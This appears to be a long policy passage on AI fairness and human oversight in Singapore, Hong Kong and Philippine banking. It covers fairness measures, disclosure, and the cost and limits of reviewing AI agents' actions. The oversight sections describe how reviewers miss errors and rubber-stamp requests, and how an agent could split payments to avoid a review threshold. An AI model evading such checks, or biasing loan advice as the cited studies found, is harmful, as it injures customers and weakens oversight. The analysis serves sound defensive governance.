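Under Part D, the firm is asked to justify any personal attributes it uses. The HSBC study found that deleting nationality from the data would have led the system to reject foreign nationals more often, so keeping it was fairer. A plausible explanation is that the same fact, such as a short local credit history, can mean something different for a newcomer than for a lifelong resident. This result is in tension with the HKMA's suggestion about anonymising data, which protects privacy but may leave a bias in place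 and make it harder to find.

In part E, the firm plans how it will monitor the system after launch. HSBC planned to run checks before a campaign, check the system's output during it, and have senior managers review the results afterwards.

*Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* (Li, 2021), a presentation by a MAS official, describes how a firm carries out this five-part assessment. The firm sets the scope, adapts the questions to the system, collects the information, chooses its measures and records why, completes the analysis, and then deals with feedback and reports the results. It does less for low-risk systems, because a large bank may have hundreds of models and a full assessment of each would be unmanageable.

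The second round of Veritas work, published in February 2022, covered the other FEAT principles and added a case from life insurance. Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI* describes a hypothetical insurer that uses a model to decide which existing bank or insurance customers can buy cover through a shorter application. The insurer's fairness objective was that false negative rates should not differ by more than 20% between groups, measured as a ratio. The false negative rate is the share of qualifying customers who were not offered the shorter application.

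The insurer's model passed on ethnicity but failed on sex, because it turned away qualifying men more often than qualifying women. The insurer then set separate cut-off scores for men and women, which brought the ratio back within the limit. But a man and a woman with identical scores could now get different answers. FEAT permits using a personal attribute to reduce a disadvantage in this way if the insurer can justify it, though some customers would probably still find it odd.

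The 20% limit came from the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that a group's selection rate in hiring should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. The insurer applied the figure to error rates, which makes the test much stricter. If the model wrongly turned away 10% of qualifying women and 15% of qualifying men, the ratio of the error rates would be 1.5, far outside the limit. The ratio of correct offers, 85% to 90%, would be 0.94, well within it. Readers of a fairness report therefore need to know which rates the firm compared.

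Both case studies used invented data because banks were unwilling to publish details of their real systems and customers. McCalman reported that the banks in the team assessed similar real systems internally, but outsiders have little evidence of how the method performs in practice. The method also lets a firm choose an objective that it already meets. McCalman hoped that firms would publish parts of their assessments so that the public could criticise the objectives, but the method is voluntary and a firm has little to gain from publishing. IAPP's *Singapore financial regulator reviews AI fairness principles* (2022) reported that MAS itself had examined whether some firms' policies and governance met the fairness principle, and had made recommendations.

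### Two measures that can disagree

Two common measures of fairness in lending are the gap in approval rates and the gap in approvals among creditworthy applicants. MathWorks, which makes the technical computing software MATLAB, calls them the statistical parity difference and the equal opportunity difference. For two groups, A and B, they are:

Approval gap = P(approved | group B) − P(approved | group A)

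Creditworthy approval gap = P(approved | creditworthy, group B) − P(approved | creditworthy, group A)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". "Creditworthy" means the person would repay. For both measures, zero means the two groups do equally well, and a negative number means group B does worse.

In this invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for a loan. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 500 would, perhaps because group B has lower and less stable incomes. The bank is choosing between two models.

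| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Creditworthy applicants | 800 | 500 | |
| Model 1: creditworthy people approved | 720 | 450 | |
| Model 1: other people approved | 20 | 50 | |
| Model 1: approval rate | 74% | 50% | −24 points |
| Model 1: approval rate among the creditworthy | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Model 2: creditworthy people approved | 580 | 475 | |
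| Model 2: other people approved | 20 | 125 | |
| Model 2: approval rate | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Model 2: approval rate among the creditworthy | 72.5% | 95% | +22.5 points |

Model 1 looks unfair if we compare the groups' overall approval rates, but perfectly fair if we compare approval rates among creditworthy people. The reverse is true of Model 2, which approves equal numbers from each group but rejects 220 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 125 people in group B who probably can't repay. A rejected applicant from group B would prefer to compare overall rates, while a reliable borrower from group A would prefer to compare rates among the creditworthy.

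The bank could close both gaps by still approving 90% of creditworthy people in each group, and also approving 290 of the 500 people in group B who would not repay, compared with 20 of the 200 in group A. Group B's approval rate would reach 74%, but many borrowers would default. To close both gaps when the groups repay at different rates, the bank must approve a very different share of the people who would not repay in each group, unless it approves everyone or no one.

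The approval rate among creditworthy people seems the better measure of how a lender treats individuals, but it is harder to calculate because a bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. The bank has to estimate the creditworthiness of the people it rejected, usually with a model built from the people it accepted, so past bias against a group can carry over into the test. The overall approval rate needs no such estimate, so it is a useful warning sign even when it is a poor basis for a final judgment.

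MAS's consortium released a toolkit with the 2022 papers, and Mondo Visione (2022) reports that it automates the assessment of fairness measures. The credit-scoring example in PyPI's *veritastool*, the listing for an earlier release, uses equal opportunity. In the newer version, AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit*, which plugs into Singapore's AI testing software, the user chooses the groups and a threshold, and the software selects a main measure if the user does not. The worked example compares customers by sex and marital status with a threshold of 80. The toolkit can also show how much accuracy a fairer model would lose and look for the variables that contribute most to a bias. It can try to reduce the bias by reweighting the training data, weakening the link between the data and the trait, or setting separate cut-offs. Because the bank must choose which groups to compare, a bank that tests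 only sex and marital status won't find a problem with nationality.

Other supervisors have also not prescribed a single measure. In a July discussion paper, ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, concluded that firms cannot fully standardise how they choose measures, thresholds and ways of correcting bias. According to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), American lenders' programmes for complying with fair-lending law are probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice. These lenders test for discrimination because the law forbids it in credit. Singapore's toolkit has been available for years, but the law does not require banks to use it.

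To test for fairness, a bank also needs to know which group each customer belongs to. Many banks do not record ethnicity or first language, and privacy law generally discourages them from collecting data they don't need for the service. Swiss Re listed this conflict between collecting little data and testing for fairness among the points on which the industry wanted more clarity.

### Measuring fairness in conversation

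A chatbot that answers questions about mortgages does not approve or reject applicants. Its replies also vary between attempts and can be partly right. ACPR found that firms cannot directly apply bias assessment methods for traditional predictive models to generative AI. It added that financial firms had not yet deployed generative AI on a large scale in uses likely to cause serious fairness problems. That may be true of credit decisions, but giving a customer a worse answer because of the language they speak is already a fairness problem.

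The simplest substitute for an approval rate is the rate of wrong answers in each language. A bank in Singapore could write 400 common questions, agree on the correct answers, and put the questions to its chatbot in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. If the chatbot gets 12 wrong in English and 36 in Tamil, the error rates are 3% and 9%, so a customer who asks in Tamil is three times as likely to be misinformed. With only 50 questions, the same rates would mean one or two wrong answers in English and four or five in Tamil, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

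Native speakers should write the test questions as customers would, including the mixture of English and Tagalog common in Manila or of English and Cantonese in Hong Kong, because translated questions are usually tidier than real ones. The bank also needs to count refusals and unhelpful answers, since a chatbot could get a low error rate in Tamil by telling most Tamil speakers to call the branch.

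Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, a weakness McCalman identified in most standard fairness measures. A cancelled credit card is a nuisance to a rich customer but can be a disaster for someone short of money. A bank could grade each wrong answer by what it would cost a customer who acted on it. Wrong branch opening hours might cost a bus fare, while an invented deadline for disputing a fraudulent payment might cost thousands of dollars.

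A bank can use matched customer profiles to test whether an AI system's recommendations are fair. It writes a profile with an age, income, savings and goals, makes a copy that differs in one trait, such as sex, and asks the system to advise both. If the system suggests a share fund to the man and a savings account to the woman, sex probably explains the difference. Because a generative system may answer the same person differently on different days, the bank also has to submit identical profiles twice. If identical pairs get different recommendations 8% of the time and pairs that differ in sex get them 14% of the time, sex accounts for about six percentage points of the 14%. The bank should then check whether the differences favour one sex, since a system that errs randomly in both directions does less harm than one that always gives women the lower-earning product.

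In a working paper first circulated in 2024, the American finance researchers Donald Bowen, McKay Price, Luke Stein and Ke Yang used a similar design for mortgages. They took real loan applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked commercial language models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. A Black applicant would have needed a credit score about 120 points higher to be approved as often. The differences were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans.

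When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates narrowed. The fix is encouragingly simple, but it also means that a sentence or two in the instructions can change who gets a loan. A bank that rewrites its chatbot's instructions to sound friendlier should probably repeat its fairness tests afterwards.

The study is a limited guide to Asia because the applications were American and the models are now old. The researchers also stated each applicant's race, whereas a model talking to a customer in Manila or Singapore would have to infer such traits from a name, an address or a way of writing. But a bank could easily reuse the design by replacing race with names typical of different communities, or by varying the quality of the English while keeping the facts of an application the same.

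### Unfair outcomes that the usual measures miss

Approval rates can miss unfair differences in how much customers receive. For example, a bank's AI agent might negotiate with customers in English over how much of a S$100 late-payment fee to cancel. Fluent speakers might get S$70 back on average, while customers who write hesitant English get S$45. If the bank counts any reduction as an approval, the two groups will have nearly the same approval rate, because almost everybody gets something.

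FEAT can apply to this case, since it protects "individuals or groups" without limiting them to particular traits. The bank would have to justify the S$25 difference. It might argue that fluent customers gave better reasons, and it could test this by having simulated customers with identical accounts give the same reason in fluent and in halting English. If the gap remained, the agent would be favouring fluency itself, which has no bearing on whether a customer deserves a refund.

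The bank can test an agent on thousands of simulated customers before launch, which it could never do with its staff, so it has less excuse for not knowing that the agent gives in more readily to articulate customers. This holds even though human staff may well do the same, which would make the agent no worse than what it replaced. A simple remedy is to have ordinary software set the refund from the account history before the conversation starts, so that the language model only has to explain it. Some persuasive customers would get less than before, and customers who never thought of bargaining would get more.

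Fairness principles are harder to apply to steering. An agent might recommend the bank's own funds to everyone, although similar funds elsewhere cost less. If it uses no personal attributes and treats men and women, Malay and Chinese customers, and young and old people alike, every gap between groups is zero. The agent would then get a perfect score in a fairness report made up of group comparisons, even though its customers are worse off.

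The measure here has to compare each customer's product with what they could have had, not with what other customers got. A bank could take the yearly cost of each recommended product and subtract the cost of the cheapest product that would have suited the customer equally well. Someone who invests S$50,000 in a fund charging 1.5% a year, when an equivalent fund charges 0.6%, pays S$450 a year too much. Averaging these amounts across all customers shows how much the steering costs them. The Veritas loan-marketing study used an early version of this idea when it compared the people the bank had targeted with customers who came on their own.

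The three definitions of fairness differ most when a system favours the bank's own products. Its outcomes are hardly "objective", the HKMA's term, and the BSP's principle covers harm to users whether or not anyone else fares better. MAS's principle is less clear because it does not state what a disadvantage is relative to. One could argue that all the bank's customers are a group at a systematic disadvantage, but a firm could reply that they are no worse off than one another. The rules on the suitability of advice are probably a better tool for MAS here than FEAT.

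### When an agent takes many steps

When an agent opens an account, collects documents and arranges a transfer, testing each step separately can hide a large difference in the final result between groups of customers. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent completes each one correctly 98% of the time for customers who write in English and 95% of the time for those who write in Tagalog. If errors at different steps are independent, it completes the whole task correctly for about 82% of customers writing in English (0.98^10) and about 60% of those writing in Tagalog (0.95^10). Each step passes the four-fifths test with a ratio of about 0.97 (95/98), but the whole task fails it with a ratio of about 0.73.

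Most of the Veritas method still works for such an agent. A bank can state a fairness objective for a whole task as easily as for a loan decision, list who might gain or lose, and have someone independent check the evidence. Comparing matched customers also works, provided that the test runs the agent through the whole task in a copy of the bank's systems, rather than only its opening message, and records each customer's outcome, such as the money refunded, the fees paid and the days taken.

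The bank should repeat its fairness tests whenever the agent's model or permissions change. For example, an agent that is newly allowed to waive fees could waive them unequally, even if its earlier assessment was excellent.

The two standard credit measures are of little use when customers send their own AI agents to deal with the bank. The bank no longer sees how well the customer writes English, which may remove one source of bias. But a customer with an expensive, capable agent may get a better deal than a customer with a free one, and the bank's records would show only that it had negotiated with two pieces of software. To detect the difference, the bank would have to compare the terms it gives to different agents acting for similar customers. Alternatively, it could prevent the difference by offering them all the same terms without bargaining.

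## Disclosure, the choice of a human, and human review

Customers cannot see a bank's fairness tests, and they need other protection when they receive a doubtful answer. Discussions of "human oversight" often conflate three safeguards. Disclosure means telling customers that they are dealing with AI and what it can get wrong. Access to a person means that customers can avoid the AI or have staff reconsider its decision. Human review means that staff check an output before it takes effect, whether or not the customer asks.

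A bank can provide disclosure, the choice of a human or human review without the other two. One bank might label its mortgage chatbot as AI, offer no phone number for reaching staff and send every reply unchecked. Another might have staff approve every reply but never mention AI. The first bank's customers know to be careful, but the second bank's customers are more likely to be told the correct fee.

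### What banks should disclose

The HKMA's circular *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (19 August 2024) covers all three safeguards. Breaching it carries no penalty in itself but can count against a bank's authorisation. On disclosure, the HKMA wants banks to tell customers that they use generative AI, what they use it for and what its limitations are, in a way that is "proper, accurate and understandable". A notice that the chatbot "may make mistakes" is accurate, but customers would learn more from one saying, for example, that it cannot see their accounts and sometimes misquotes early repayment fees.

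Under MAS's FEAT principles of 2018, firms should disclose their use of AI proactively as part of their general communication with customers. If a customer asks, the firm should also explain which data it used in a decision, how the data affected it and what the consequences may be. MAS's draft Guidelines of 2025 tie the amount of transparency to the risk rating. According to Baker McKenzie, the considerations include how far the firm relies on AI for the final decision and how much the outcome affects the customer. A bank could therefore disclose less about a chatbot that gives branch opening hours than about a system that rejects loan applications.

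The BSP wants clear disclosure when AI "influences financial decisions", The Manila Times reported. This wording probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that only gives opening hours, but a Hong Kong bank would have to disclose that chatbot if it used generative AI. It is less clear whose decisions the BSP means. A chatbot that quotes loan rates makes no decision for the bank, but customers may well borrow based on its answers. A Philippine bank would be safer assuming that customers' decisions count too.

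### Whether disclosure changes what customers do

Disclosure can greatly change customers' behaviour when they are free to walk away. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by the marketing researchers Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong, Zheng Fang and Zhe Qu, reports a field experiment in which either a chatbot or a human made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company in Asia. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. The effect may be smaller now, because the chatbots were primitive by current standards and people have become much more used to talking to AI. But the result explains why a bank might prefer to put the disclosure where few customers will notice it.

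Customers who stay in the conversation after disclosure may not become more sceptical. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages shifted opinions by nearly ten points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Policy arguments differ from fee quotations, but supervisors should hesitate to treat an "AI assistant" label as protection for customers who are quoted a wrong fee.

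Warnings about limits seem to work better when they accompany a particular answer. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. In 2025 Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested several ways of discouraging over-reliance on AI, including a disclaimer, with 400 people. People relied less on wrong advice, but generally became no better at telling when to rely on the AI. A warning on every reply therefore gives customers little help in choosing which replies to check.

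### When nobody reads the notice

Suppose a bank in Manila offers an agent that manages savings. Before using it, the customer sees an 1,800-word notice explaining that the agent is AI, that it may misjudge how soon the customer will need the money, and that it can move savings into time deposits with a penalty for early withdrawal. The notice would take about seven minutes to read, but the customer presses "agree" after four seconds. A month later the agent moves ₱200,000 into a time deposit, and the customer pays a penalty to withdraw it for a hospital bill.

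Most customers would behave like this one. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms of service would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Almost all agreed to the terms, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

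An acknowledgement button still has a legal use in the Philippines, where BSP Circular No. 1160 requires banks to have clients sign a written or electronic disclosure statement (Sillada, 2023, *Bangko Sentral amends regulations on financial consumer protection*). A logged click is evidence that the customer received the notice, but poor evidence that they understood it. Customer understanding is the stated aim of disclosure in the HKMA's circular.

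A click does not transfer responsibility to the customer either. Under the BSP's principles, management, developers and stakeholders remain accountable for decisions "despite recommendations given by the AI systems", according to DivinaLaw's *BSP Memorandum No. M 2026 031* (2026). The Manila bank could reasonably use the click to show that the customer had allowed the agent to open time deposits, but not to excuse the agent for ignoring a message about an operation next month.

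Just before the transfer, the bank could have asked a single question, such as "Do you want to lock up ₱200,000 until March, knowing that early withdrawal costs ₱1,500?" Customers are far more likely to read a sentence about their own money than a general notice. But if the agent asks ten times a week, they will probably start pressing "yes" without reading. An examiner could ask the bank to quiz 200 customers who pressed "agree" in the past week. If only 30 know that the agent can lock up their savings, the notice has failed, even if the bank has a complete log of clicks.

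### Reaching a person

While banks are in the early stage of using generative AI with customers, the HKMA expects them to let customers opt out and ask for a person to intervene in a decision, "as far as practicable". Where a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should give customers a channel to request a review. As technology develops, the HKMA will also accept other measures that achieve the same effect.

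Some of this latitude is necessary. A bank that uses generative AI to spot suspicious transfers can't let customers opt out, because thieves would opt out too. It can only offer honest customers a review after it has blocked their transfers. But a bank can always send a chatbot customer to staff, so "practicable" in that case mostly means affordable. The HKMA sets no limit on waiting times. If the chatbot answers at once and the telephone queue takes 40 minutes, customers formally have the option, but most will give up. An examiner would learn more from comparing the two waiting times than from checking that the menu has a button for staff.

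Once a bank decides that its "early stage" is over, customers who want to opt out can no longer clearly rely on the circular. This seems a poor fit for agents, which are likely to gain new powers over time. A customer might be happy for an agent to answer questions in its first year but want to avoid it in its third, when it can close accounts.

In Singapore, the FEAT principles ask firms to provide channels through which customers can enquire about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review. The review should consider relevant, verified information from the customer. For example, a self-employed applicant whose loan the system rejected could submit recent invoices. FEAT has no time limit like Hong Kong's "early stage", but it also has no opt-out, so the customer's protection starts only after the decision. FEAT does not require a person to carry out the review. A bank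 could send the appeal to a second model, which would be a poor safeguard if both models misread invoices in the same way.

The Philippine rules focus on whether customers can reach their bank. In its *Memorandum No. M-2022-029* (2022) on electronic payments, the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas asked for a wide range of contact channels and for timely, adequate responses to concerns sent through them. It gave hotlines, email and chatbots as examples, so a chatbot counts as a contact channel in its own right. The rules on fraud are stricter. Banks must provide reporting channels around the clock, immediately acknowledge reports in writing, and give provisional credit or hold funds while they investigate, according to RegAlert's *Protection of Consumer Assets Against Fraud and Misuse* (2024). These provisions do not guarantee that a person will respond to the customer.

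A customer who is unhappy with how the bank handled a complaint can take it to the BSP, and then choose mediation or adjudication. Conventus Law lists the ways to file, which include post, email, a visit in person and the BSP's own chatbot, so a complaint about a bank's chatbot could also begin with a chatbot. Staff at BSP regional offices and branches also help people to file, which may be the most reliable way for someone who struggles with apps to reach a human.

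All these arrangements depend on the customer asking. The HKMA encouraged banks to explore using AI to identify vulnerable customers who need more protection or education, customers who may need a product's terms clarified, and customers who are making riskier transactions and should get a fraud alert. For example, a system could detect that a customer has asked the same question about a transfer four times, or has mentioned a recent death in the family, and offer a call from staff.

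Such a system would often be wrong. Suppose 2,000 of a bank's 100,000 customers are vulnerable, and the system correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 1,600 vulnerable customers and 4,900 others, so about three in four flags would be mistaken. That is acceptable if the bank responds with a friendly phone call, but not if it blocks transfers or withdraws products. The list would also be valuable to a sales team, because people who struggle to understand a product may be easier to sell to. The HKMA noted that the same technology lets banks design and promote products for individual customers. A bank that builds such a list should keep it away from marketing staff and from any agent that sells.

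### The argument for human review

In the early stage, the HKMA wants a human in the loop, meaning a person who retains control in the decision-making process to ensure that outputs are accurate and not misleading. For example, staff would read a chatbot's draft replies and send only the correct ones. The HKMA also mentions human review as one way to remove bias.

A bank could use the checks to decide when the early stage is over. If staff examine 3,000 replies and find no serious errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. This assumes staff notice every error. If they notice only 70%, the limit rises to about one in 700. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could make about 14 serious errors daily.

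MAS's draft extended human oversight beyond an early stage and called for firms to review their controls regularly. MAS also wanted oversight to account for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily) and the fatigue of making many decisions in a row, and it wanted a record of when people intervened (Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*). The BSP likewise wants human oversight throughout a system's life cycle, though a bank could meet this by monitoring the system without approving each output.

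A bank that pays staff to approve AI outputs gains protection only if the reviewer sees each output in time to stop it, can tell whether it is wrong, and is willing to reject it.

How long a reviewer has depends on the task. A letter about a mortgage can wait until tomorrow, but a customer in a live chat will not wait long, and an instant payment may be impossible to recover. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in June that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). One response is to hurry the reviewer. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI advice. In 7% of cases, wrong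 advice led the experts to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The study was small, and a bank's reviewers may have far less training.

Reviewers who know the subject can still miss errors. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received correct advice on every case, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

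One experiment did include people working alone. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks to do with or without GPT-4, including a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong. Of the consultants working without AI, 84% solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those using AI. Many of those who failed with AI could presumably have found the right answer themselves, but the model had given them a plausible wrong one.

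Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in a meta-analysis and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. For a bank, this suggests that review adds most where staff have information the system lacks, such as that a customer phoned yesterday in distress, and least where they recheck arithmetic the system rarely gets wrong, which may introduce new mistakes.

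The premise that reviewers are willing to reject an AI's recommendation is perhaps the weakest. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in 2025 in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the AI. In a study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people chose between job candidates. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one, but followed a biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time.

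People who approve an agent's actions outside the laboratory show a similar pattern. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself. But someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests will probably read the next one less carefully.

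A bank can measure how often its reviewers catch the AI's errors. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a 2026 letter to the editor in The Business Times, argues for such measurement in general. One method is to plant known errors in the review queue. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take ten points. The bank can also have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that designs of this kind, which force people to think first, reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs least, and using them takes longer.

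### What it takes to check 10,000 actions a day

Suppose a bank's AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, such as refunds, transfers and changes of address, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 333 hours a day, so the bank needs 42 full-time reviewers working eight hours each without breaks. If the agent runs seven days a week and the reviewers work five, the bank needs about 59, before allowing for holidays or sick leave.

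The work also arrives unevenly. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 333 hours of checking would occupy 14 reviewers at a time, who together can clear 420 actions an hour. If 1,000 actions arrive between noon and one o'clock, 580 are still waiting at one, and some customers will wait more than an hour for a refund that the agent prepared in seconds. The bank could hire enough reviewers for the peak and pay some to sit idle at night, or press reviewers to spend only 30 seconds on each action.

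Even 42 careful reviewers would miss errors, partly because errors would be rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading payment instructions is a different task, but if the same 30% miss rate applied and 1% of the agent's actions were wrong, the reviewers would stop 70 of the day's 100 errors and miss 30. If they also wrongly rejected 2% of the 9,900 correct actions, 198 customers would be refused needlessly. Stopping 70 errors may well justify those refusals when the payments are house deposits, but hardly when they are S$5 refunds.

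The table compares full review with three cheaper arrangements for the same agent. The shares and times are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Actions checked a day | Minutes each | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action beforehand | 10,000 | 2 | 333 | 42 |
| Check a random 5% | 500 | 2 | 17 | about 2 |
| Check the riskiest 3% beforehand | 300 | 10 | 50 | about 6 |
| Investigate the 1% that customers dispute | 100 | 20 | 33 | about 4 |

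Random sampling is good at finding common faults. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions a day, 1% of them are wrong, and reviewers notice 70% of the errors they see. A daily sample of 500 then has about a 97% chance of revealing at least one error on the first day. But the sample includes only about five of the day's 100 errors, so it doesn't help the customers affected by the other 95. Sampling is also likely to miss rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 empties a customer's account, the chance that it falls in that day's sample is 5%.

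With thresholds, the bank sends only certain actions to a person, such as payments above S$1,000 or to a new recipient. Reviewers then have ten minutes for each action instead of two, and errors are probably more common among the actions they review. An agent, or a fraudster steering it, could avoid the S$1,000 threshold by making nine payments of S$900, so the bank also needs a limit on the total. SAFR, the framework CNA reported in July for checks before an agent acts, can automatically pass an action to a person.

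Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, has urged banks and wealth managers to limit agents' autonomy over clients' money. *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) reports that he asked why an AI agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. The comparison with human staff helps set a first threshold, because a bank already knows how much a junior employee may pay out without a second signature. That limit may still be too generous for an agent, which can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Thresholds also go out of date, so, as the letter in The Business Times argued, banks should check whether their escalation points still match the risks when agents take on new tasks.

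Reviewing an AI agent's action afterwards is enough if the bank can undo it. Staff can reverse a wrongly waived fee a week later, or unfreeze a card the same day if the agent froze it by mistake. Later review is little use for an instant payment to a stranger. A bank can make some payments reversible by holding them for a day, which gives customers and staff time to object, but a customer paying for emergency surgery would need a way round the delay. Relying on customers' complaints alone is risky because customers don't dispute errors they don't notice.

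The three cheaper arrangements together need about 100 hours of review a day, or 13 reviewers, and would probably protect customers better than 42 people approving every action. But they are hard to reconcile with the HKMA's definition of a human in the loop, since no person controls the 97% of actions that fall below the thresholds. A Hong Kong bank could start with full review of a small number of actions and widen the agent's limits as evidence accumulates. In Singapore, a bank could justify the combination through its risk rating, provided it can show how many errors its reviewers catch.

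## Rules for automated financial advice

Singapore, Hong Kong and the Philippines had rules on investment advice long before banks had chatbots. The rules apply whether a firm deals with customers through a person, a questionnaire or a language model. Many are binding, unlike most of the AI principles described so far. But they apply in full only when the system gives advice, so a firm has to know what counts as advice.

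### Advice, information and orders

A chatbot can provide information, give advice and execute an order within a minute. Information is a fact about a product, such as a fund's yearly fee. Advice is a recommendation or opinion on whether to buy, sell or keep the product. Execution means making a trade that the customer has already chosen.

Singapore's Financial Advisers Act covers advising others about investment products, in conversation or in writing. MAS guidelines from July 2019 set out how it decides whether someone is giving such advice, according to A&O Shearman's *Regulatory Developments Affecting Financial Advisers*. Chambers' *Tighter MAS Measures on Digital Financial Content in Singapore* explains that people who post about money online may need a licence if they recommend specific products or tailor advice to someone's circumstances, and that a disclaimer alone does not change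 this. Helping investors place orders may require a separate licence. Banks do not need an adviser's licence, but the Act's rules of conduct still bind them.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance defines advising on securities as giving advice on whether to buy or sell them, which ones, when and on what terms. The main text for online services is the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC)'s *Guidelines on Online Distribution and Advisory Platforms* (2018). They took effect in April 2019 and cover both securities firms and banks registered to do securities business. The Guidelines do not have the force of law, but a court can take them into account, and a breach can lead the SFC to question whether a firm is fit to hold its licence.

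The SFC's answers to firms' questions about the Guidelines, last updated in December 2020, give examples of what counts as a recommendation. A list of funds chosen by objective criteria, such as past performance, does not count as one. A list shown straight after a risk questionnaire with the words "these products may suit you" does, and so does a cash rebate on one particular fund.

### What suitability requires

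Suitability is the duty to recommend only what fits the customer's means, aims and knowledge. In Singapore, an adviser must have a reasonable basis for recommending an investment product to someone who can be expected to rely on the recommendation. In Hong Kong, a firm must judge suitability by what it knows about the client and what it should have found out through reasonable enquiry.

According to the SFC, a firm meets the duty mainly by studying the product, learning about the client and matching the two. Relevant facts about the client include investment goals, experience, tolerance for losses, how soon the money may be needed and how much of it is already in similar products. Comparing the client's risk score with the product's may not be enough. For example, a "medium" risk fund is not a match for a 64-year-old with a "medium" score if she needs the money to buy a flat in March.

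The firm must assess suitability before it carries out the trade. If the duty applies and the product is unsuitable, the firm must refuse the order even if the client insists. It may rely on what clients tell it unless this contradicts its own records. The less it knows about a client, the more conservative it should be. A medium-risk client can hold some high-risk funds if the portfolio as a whole is suitable.

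Suitability rules also deal better than the fairness principles with steering customers toward products that benefit the firm. Under the SFC's Guidelines, firms should consider available alternatives, including similar products that cost less, and should not recommend products mainly because they earn the firm a commission. A bank whose tool sends every customer to its own expensive funds would have difficulty complying, even though it treats all customers alike.

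### The older rules for robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is a service that uses algorithms to give investment advice directly to customers, with little or no human involvement. MAS issued guidelines for these services in October 2018. Its earlier consultation paper, *Provision of Digital Advisory Services*, distinguished tools that customers use themselves from tools that help a human adviser, and used the term "digital advisers" only for firms offering the first kind. The SFC made a similar distinction. Both regulators' guidelines cover tools with fixed rules, including those that MAS's new AI Guidelines exclude.

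MAS made a firm's board and senior managers ultimately responsible for the algorithm, according to *MAS issues guidelines for providers of digital advisory services* (Hamblin, 2018). They must approve the tool's design, decide who may change it, and employ people who understand the method. The tool must gather the necessary information and resolve contradictory answers. It should also have "knock-out questions" to exclude unsuitable customers, such as people who say they cannot afford to lose any of their savings.

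Before launch, a firm should test the tool on hypothetical customers and check that each gets the right risk profile and portfolio. A questionnaire with eight questions and four possible answers to each has 65,536 combinations of answers, and a computer can test them all. Customers can type anything into a language model, so the firm can test only a sample of inputs.

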